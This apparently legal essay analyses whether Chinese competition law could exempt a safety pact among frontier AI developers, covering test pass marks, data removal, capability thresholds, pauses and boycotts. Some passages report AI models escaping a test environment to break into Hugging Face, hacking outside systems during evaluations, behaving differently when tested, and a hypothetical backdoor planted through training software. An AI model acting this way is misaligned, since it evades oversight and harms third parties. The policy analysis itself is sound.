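On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed something close to term (d) in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on those limits and show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

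Under Chinese law, the classification of a term depends on what the members must stop doing. If a member may finish a model and use it internally but not sell it, the term limits output. If the member may not build the model at all, the term restricts the development of a new product. The prohibition names both kinds of restriction. OpenAI's proposal would probably fall under the second, since it concerns how capable the systems become and not only which ones are sold.

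The words "until safeguards exist" limit how long the restriction lasts, but it is still an agreement not to sell. If the other four members vote on whether the safeguards are good enough, a developer's competitors control its launch date. Published criteria and an outside examiner would reduce that control but would not remove the agreement.

The Seoul commitments are easier to defend, even though they include a promise not to develop or deploy models whose risks are intolerable. Each signatory decides for itself which risks are intolerable, so one may stop where another goes ahead. If the Chinese signatories agreed on a single threshold, their parallel safety policies would become an agreement of the kind described in term (d).

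Term (e) goes further than anything Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation, which would not require an agreement between competitors. It also describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. For example, Anthropic decided alone to delay its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

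Amodei also still considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development. Lifland (2026) quotes this passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and disagrees with it. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

A joint pause fits the fourth named kind almost exactly, since that kind includes limits on research. Setting the computing limit higher than any member expected to reach within two years would not help much. SAMR would not need to prove that the pact had an effect, and it can fine members just for signing, even if they could argue that they had not yet given up anything.

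American developers face a similar problem. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. A pause that included Chinese developers would have to satisfy both countries' laws. It would also need political support, and an analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms.

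If Anthropic publicly explains why it has delayed a model and a Chinese developer then decides to do the same, both have probably acted independently. But a developer that announces "we will stop for six weeks if our three main rivals do" is inviting them to coordinate. If they all stop the following Monday, SAMR could treat the announcement as a communication of intentions that suggests a concerted practice.

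### Refusing to deal with outsiders

Term (f) is the easiest to classify, because it is a plain joint boycott. Several signatories of the 2024 commitments also rent out computing power. If three large cloud services refused to serve a small developer at once, it might be unable to train or run its models.

The members might argue that the Provisions forbid boycotts of particular firms, while "developers that have not signed" is an open category. This argument is unlikely to succeed when there are so few leading developers that everyone knows which ones have not signed. It is somewhat more plausible if the members refuse to supply anyone, including each other, whose model fails a published test, although that is still a joint refusal to trade.

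Each developer can set safety conditions by itself. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot's licence for the model places commercial obligations on some companies that offer it as a service. Moonshot could also require those companies to block certain requests. That condition would be part of a vertical agreement, but if all five developers agreed to put it in their licences, their agreement with each other would be horizontal.

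Keeping the incident reports within the pact is less serious than refusing to trade, because an outsider would not lose any product it could previously buy. The outsider might still have a complaint if the reports became essential for building a safe model and the members refused every request to join. SAMR could then consider the catch-all provision.

### Which market the developers compete in

The relevant market helps identify which developers are competitors and is part of the evidence of harm for any term under the catch-all.

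The Provisions define a market mainly by which products buyers would switch to. The authority can look at the products' characteristics, uses and sales channels, and at how buyers react to price changes. It may also consider how easily other suppliers could start making the product. "AI" is almost certainly too broad a market, since a hospital that needs software to read X-rays will not switch to a coding assistant. But a developer of a general model for coding might be able to offer one for legal research fairly quickly, which would support a wider market for general-purpose models.

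Open-weight models complicate the analysis. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API, but customers can also download the model and run it themselves. Buying access and running the model are probably close substitutes for some large companies, but a small shop without engineers or suitable computers has less choice.

Suppose Chinese businesses use 100 units of AI services a year. They buy 40 from the pact's members and 20 from other Chinese developers, and use another 10 from abroad. They get the remaining 30 by running open-weight models themselves, and 20 of those 30 come from models that the members developed. The members' share then depends on how the authority counts:

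| Market | Members' share |
|---|---|
| Services sold by Chinese developers | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| The same, plus open-weight models, treated as independent competition | 40 of 90 (44%) |
| The same, with each open-weight model counted for its developer | 60 of 90 (67%) |
| The same, plus foreign services | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Treating all open-weight models as independent competition understates the pact's importance. Customers can keep using versions they have already downloaded, but the members control whether new ones appear. Terms (d) and (e) affect future models, so for those terms it makes more sense to attribute each model to its developer.

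Older downloadable models may also be poor substitutes for the models a pact holds back. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models trail the leading ones by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That lag probably matters to a company that buys AI to find software flaws before attackers do, though it may not matter to one that uses AI to translate invoices.

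Foreign models are technically comparable to Chinese ones but do not always compete with them commercially. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that its model scored 65.7% on a coding test, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This shows which products Moonshot measures itself against, but not whether customers in China can buy them.

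Developers of chatbots and image generators offered to the public in China must register them with the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. The Provisions treat trade barriers between regions as a factor in defining the geographic market, so the registration requirement supports treating China as a separate market for public chatbots. The market for open-weight models could be wider, because a Chinese company may be able to download a foreign model and run it on its own computers.

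## Whether those terms could be exempted

As drafted, only the pass mark in term (b) and a short list of training data in term (c) have a realistic chance of exemption. The capability threshold in (d) would probably fail, the training pause in (e) almost certainly would, and the boycott in (f) has hardly any argument in its favour. The ranking of (c), (d) and (e) could change, because how much a term restricts, and for how long, matters more than what kind of term it is. For example, a broad data list is harder to defend than a narrow threshold, and a two-week emergency pause is easier to defend than an open-ended one.

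These judgements are based on the text of Article 20, since no agreement has yet won an exemption. Most depend on ground 4, so the pact's members would first have to show that AI safety is a social public interest.

### AI safety as a social public interest

To argue for an exemption, the members could start with existing law. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services list the social public interest, the phrase used in ground 4, among the things they protect. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision.

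On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law, with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. China still has no single national AI statute, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also said that no one company, industry or country could solve AI safety alone (Sina Finance, 2026). Wang was calling for international cooperation, but developers could use the same reasoning to argue that they need to cooperate with each other.

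The starkest warning came later that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and could even threaten human survival. The essay also describes AI-driven attacks on water and power systems in several cities in 2026. According to Tsinghua CISS, a university research centre on security, China's position is that AI safety is a "global public good". If ground 4 covers algae in a lake, it should arguably also cover a city's electricity supply.

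The best reply is that an official and a party journal cannot create an exemption under ground 7. They mostly called for laws, official standards and international cooperation, and neither told competitors to agree on limits. A judge could therefore accept that AI safety is a public interest and still think the developers should leave it to the government.

The government also wants AI to develop quickly. At a July press conference, the planning commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up work on an AI law and praised DeepSeek and Moonshot for their trillion-parameter models (IT之家, 2026). Wang's November announcement included transition periods, lighter compliance burdens and regulatory sandboxes (凤凰网, *中国给AI装上“安全阀”*, 2026). The commission also plans to work out how key industries should use AI (证券时报 [Securities Times], 2026). Even Qing Yuan asked governments to leave reasonable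 room for industrial experiments.

Zhong Yan (2026) distinguished most clearly between stopping AI development and making it safer. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong wrote that refusing to develop AI was definitely not the answer, but urged leading companies to proceed cautiously and put the necessary guardrails in place.

The members seem to have the better argument on whether AI safety is a public interest, but the reply to it matters more once that question is settled. Official texts support guardrails much more clearly than halts, so a release test is easier to present as serving the public than a pause. The planned AI law could also make it harder to argue that the members' own rules are necessary, because they no longer need a rule for a danger that a mandatory standard covers.

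The public interest can also be a ground for challenging a pact. Under the 2024 Judicial Interpretation, prosecutors at city level and above can sue over monopoly conduct that harms the public interest.

### The common pass mark

For term (b), the members should rely mainly on ground 2, since they are unifying a specification. That ground refers to "products", a word that fits a downloadable model better than one customers use online, so they should also cite ground 4.

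Suppose the test checks whether an AI agent stops when its user tells it to, and members may not sell a model that fails more than once in 10,000 attempts. An agent that keeps deleting files after a stop command is a worse product, and a laboratory can measure how often this happens. The members can therefore show that their rule is able to improve quality.

Necessity is harder to show, because the members could instead publish each model's score and let customers choose. That may be enough if a faulty agent harms only its owner, but it would not protect other people. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently looking for material about the test. Published scores would not have helped Hugging Face, because it was not the one deciding whether to use the models.

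The pass mark should not severely restrict competition as long as several existing models can meet it. Each member may still choose its own design, price and launch date, and try to exceed the mark. Users share the benefit because they get a more obedient agent.

This is the only substantial restriction in the pact that a court would be more likely than not to exempt, but only if the members present good test results. Exemption is less likely if the official benchmark Chinese authorities are building covers the same danger, or if the pass mark is so high that every current model fails.

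### Removing dangerous training data

Ground 4 suits term (c) best, and whether the term is necessary depends on how the members distribute their models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous questions or admit only vetted customers. Once it publishes the weights, users can remove these safeguards, so keeping the material out of training may be the only lasting protection. The members would have a stronger case if the term applied only to open-weight models.

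They must also prove that removal works, but Moonshot's own cuts reduced its model's hacking ability only modestly. According to Zhou Li (2026), Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all publish their leading models' weights, which companies can run without a licence fee. If one of the three stayed outside the pact, criminals could download its model instead.

If the list contains only recipes for nerve agents, the members might not need an exemption, and if they did, they would have a good chance of getting one.

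A list that covers everything about software flaws would be harder to exempt, because security companies would get worse tools and their clients would wait longer for repairs. Many of the people hurt by the restriction would be consumers who are supposed to share the benefit. The term also has no end date, which makes it harder to defend than a threshold that lifts when a safeguard is ready. The members could improve it by allowing a separate version for vetted security firms, but each member would have to decide for itself who qualifies and what to charge.

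### The capability threshold

The members would rely on ground 4 for term (d), and perhaps on ground 1 if they use the delay to develop safeguards. Their main difficulty is that capability is only a rough guide to danger. A model might exceed the threshold because it drafts better contracts, without being any better at designing a pathogen.

Term (b) is the obvious milder option, because it holds back only models that fail a safety test. The members would have to explain why that is not enough. They might show that nobody has a reliable test for a particular danger, or that models behave better when they detect a test. Even then, they would need to show that releasing the model in stages, starting with a few vetted customers, would not be enough either.

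The threshold also restricts competition on the quality that many customers care about most. Members would still compete on price, and that competition is strong. Zhou reports that the leading Chinese open-weight models cost much less than comparable closed American models for the same amount of text, sometimes less than a tenth as much. Because price competition would continue, the agreement is less harmful than a price cartel. But the members supply around 60% of the market on most of the counts given earlier, and none of them could win customers with a model above the threshold.

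A court would probably consider what each member gives up. If one member is about to cross the threshold and the other four are a year behind, the four lose nothing and gain time to catch up. Emails in which they celebrate this would badly damage the safety argument.

Exemption is therefore unlikely as the term stands. The members would have a stronger case if the term covered one well-defined dangerous ability, such as guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen, instead of general capability, and if they released the model as soon as an outside examiner confirmed that the safeguard worked.

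### The training pause

The members' best argument for term (e) is that any member that stopped alone would lose out to the others. The Chinese scholars Li and Hu accept this reasoning for industries with too many factories. They describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm does best by keeping its plants open while the others close theirs. An agreement can solve this problem, but Li and Hu would allow one only in a severe crisis, after other tools have failed, and under the authority's strict supervision.

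The comparison helps the developers less than it seems to. Closing surplus factories leaves the remaining ones free to produce as much as they like, whereas a training pause stops all five developers' most ambitious work at once, and nobody supervises the pause.

A computing limit would also block harmless projects, such as training a very large weather model that everyone agreed was safe. A milder agreement would stop only training runs that showed a specified warning sign.

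The pause would have the most trouble meeting the conditions on competition and consumers. If every developer joined, none would be left to compete on the next generation of models, but the pause may not reduce the danger much if some stay out and carry on. Consumers would also wait longer for better services, and in return they would avoid a disaster that might not have happened anyway.

A recent American case shows that paying users might complain about such a pact. On 12 September 2026 the heads of the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Six days later, paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).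 They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They built the complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Chinese subscribers could bring a similar claim, and the pact itself would be proof of an agreement. To get an exemption, the members would then have to prove all four facts that a court requires, and they would almost certainly fail.

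A short emergency pause has better prospects of exemption. Suppose all five developers use the same open-source training software, and an engineer discovers that an intruder has altered it so that every new model will contain a hidden instruction. The developers stop the affected runs for two weeks while they repair the software. The danger is specific, the pause ends with the repair, and customers lose very little. Such a pause looks much more like sharing masks in an epidemic than like a cartel, and it might even qualify more easily than the threshold in term (d).

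### The refusal to deal

Term (f) fits no ground well. The members could argue under ground 4 that outsiders will adopt safety measures only under pressure. But the term punishes developers for not signing, even if their models are safer than the members' own.

The joint refusal is also unnecessary, because each member can set its own conditions. The 2024 Judicial Interpretation lets even a dominant company refuse a customer that rejects appropriate terms or ignores reasonable requirements. A cloud service could require its customers to test their models, and turn away those that don't, without consulting its rivals.

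Those terms would have almost no chance of exemption. If an excluded developer had to close, customers would have fewer models to choose from and the members would have fewer competitors.

Limiting the refusal to developers whose models fail a published test would help a little, because it would give the rule some connection to safety. The members would still have to explain why it was not enough for each of them to decide separately.

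### Proving the harm that a pact avoids

A claimant can measure lost output with ordinary business records. Under the 2024 Judicial Interpretation, a court calculating damages can compare prices and market shares before, during and after the agreement, or look at a similar market that the agreement did not affect. If the exact loss is hard to calculate, the court can set a reasonable amount. The members have no comparable way to count attacks that never took place.

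Suppose they hold back a model for six months, and its customers lose time savings worth RMB 200 million. If they had released it, there would have been a 2% chance that criminals used it in an attack costing RMB 20 billion. Customers would bear a quarter of that damage, and other people the rest. The result depends on how far the agreement reduces the chance of an attack:

| RMB million | Chance falls to 1.8% | Chance falls to 0.5% | Chance falls to zero |
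|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage avoided | 40 | 300 | 400 |
| Customers' lost time savings | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| **Net result for society** | **−160** | **+100** | **+200** |
| Customers' quarter of the avoided damage | 10 | 75 | 100 |
| **Net result for customers** | **−190** | **−125** | **−100** |

Society loses if the agreement reduces the chance to 1.8% and gains if it reduces it to 0.5%, and two experts could easily disagree about which figure is right. Customers lose in every column, even if the agreement removes the danger completely. The agreement could therefore never qualify under the strict reading of the consumer condition, but it might under the looser one, since customers do receive part of the benefit.

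The members could meet the consumer condition more easily if the danger threatened everyone than if it were local. Suppose the damage would fall evenly on the whole population, and half the population were customers. In the last column, customers would then avoid RMB 200 million of damage and break even. But a catastrophe that affected everyone is much harder to estimate, because it has never happened.

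Incident rates are one of several kinds of evidence that could help. Anthropic found that its Claude models had hacked into other organisations' systems three times in more than 141,000 evaluations, or roughly once in 47,000, 凤凰网 reports. A court can examine that figure, but it does not show how much damage such an incident would do in ordinary use, or how many incidents a pact would prevent.

A controlled comparison could partly fill that gap. An independent laboratory could ask untrained volunteers to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, using either an ordinary search engine or one of two versions of a model that differ only in the safeguard. If 30 of 100 volunteers succeed with the unprotected model, 4 with the protected one and 3 with the search engine, the members have good evidence that the safeguard removes most of the added danger. For a pause or a threshold, they would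 also have to show that a delay gives them time to build such a safeguard.

The members also need evidence of what they would have done without the agreement. The most useful document might be an old internal memo in which one member's safety team proposed a delay and its managers refused because competitors would not wait. That would support both causation and necessity. A launch plan showing that the company had already decided to delay would weaken the case on both.

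*Synthetic futures and competition law* proposes more generally that competition authorities apply the precautionary principle when they face uncertain harm in complex systems. The members could cite it to argue that a well-supported probability counts as a "concrete and real" effect. But the 2024 Judicial Interpretation still requires them to prove their case, so they could not rely on precaution in place of test results. A claimant could also use the same principle to warn against uncertain damage to innovation.

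### Redrafting the pact

The members could improve their position considerably by rewriting the pact. The table gives one version of each restrictive term and a rough judgement of its chances:

| Term | Redrafted promise | Chance as first drafted | Chance after redrafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Safety tests | Meet a published minimum score in any way; every developer may use the laboratory | Fair | Good |
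| (c) Training data | Remove specified chemical and biological weapons material from open-weight models; an outside panel reviews the list every year | Good for a short list, poor for a broad one | Good, if the members need an exemption at all |
| (d) Capability threshold | Hold back a model with one specified dangerous ability until an examiner confirms a safeguard; the term expires after six months | Poor | Uncertain |
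| (e) Training pause | Stop affected runs for up to 14 days after an examiner confirms a shared flaw | Very poor | Fair |
| (f) Refusal to deal | Delete the term; each company sets its own conditions | Almost none | No exemption needed |

Independent testers make the biggest difference to terms (b) and (d), because competitors no longer decide when a member may launch. The testers' pay should not depend on the result, and a developer should be able to appeal to a second laboratory.

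Time limits help only if the restriction ends, and a six-month term that renews automatically is effectively permanent. The members should have to produce new evidence before each renewal, and any of them should be free to leave immediately. The right to leave is also useful because, under the 2024 Judicial Interpretation, a party to an agreement between competitors cannot recover from the others the losses it suffered while taking part.

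Open membership addresses the complaint that the pact shuts out rivals, but if every developer joins, less competition remains outside it. Members can reduce this problem by letting developers use the laboratory without signing the pact. Outsiders could then prove that their models are safe without being bound by the pass mark.

The members should also avoid sharing commercial information with each other. Li and Hu warn that even a harmless-looking agreement between competitors can become a hidden cartel if the firms are in frequent contact while carrying it out. A testing laboratory needs to know when a model will arrive, but it should not tell the developer's competitors that date, how many models are waiting, or who submitted them.

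Finally, the members should put the incident reports and the laboratory in contracts separate from any threshold or pause, because a court can strike down clauses that are closely tied to a void one. The Luqiao ruling suggested this, and the 2024 Judicial Interpretation now expressly allows it.

Redrafting weakens the pact, because the terms that are easiest to exempt also restrict the least. If a safeguard takes two years to build, a threshold that expires after six months may achieve very little. The members may then do better to ask the State Council for an exemption under ground 7, or to ask the government for a mandatory standard.

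### Scholarship on antitrust and AI safety

Most research on this problem concerns Europe or the United States. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers, ranging from helping a rival that is close to a breakthrough to sharing windfall profits. They focused on EU law and concluded that several forms could infringe Article 101, the EU's ban on restrictive agreements, but they also suggested ways to reduce the conflict.

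The American work takes a similar view of the hardest term, a coordinated pause. Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that a pause gives developers time to investigate and reduce a danger. But in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead accepts that a court could readily treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output, and proposes amending an American statute on joint research to protect output limits that demonstrably reduce risk. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review, and only specific safety triggers would qualify.

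Those features would also help a pact qualify for exemption under Article 20. Felstead wants Congress to give developers some protection before they act, whereas Chinese developers would have to adopt the same safeguards without knowing whether SAMR or a court would find them sufficient.

Many antitrust specialists oppose a special exemption. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them about agreed slowdowns, the most common answer was to reject an exemption but welcome official guidance. One contributor objected to weighing competitive harm against safety benefits, partly because antitrust agencies lack the expertise. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

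The objection to weighing safety is weaker in China because the legislature has told courts and regulators to consider public interests under ground 4. The worry about expertise applies equally, since SAMR's officials know how to investigate a cement cartel but would need outside help to judge whether a model can design a pathogen.

Chinese scholarship on AI and competition has mostly dealt with questions other than exemption. Wang Lei (2026) studies large companies' control over data and computing power, and proposes that these companies and the antitrust authorities regulate the field together. Chen Bing and Dong Siyan (2025) argue that competition policy for general-purpose models should focus mainly on innovation and treat safety as a minimum requirement. *Antitrust in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (Zheng, 2025) compares China with the EU and the United States on access to data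 and computing.

None of these works seems to examine whether Article 20 could exempt a safety pact. Li and Hu's legal analysis comes closest, although it concerns price wars and surplus factories. They want the authorities to issue detailed exemption rules, drawing on foreign experience, and to clarify them through individual cases. Until then, they say, firms that would like to specialise or do research together may not dare to.
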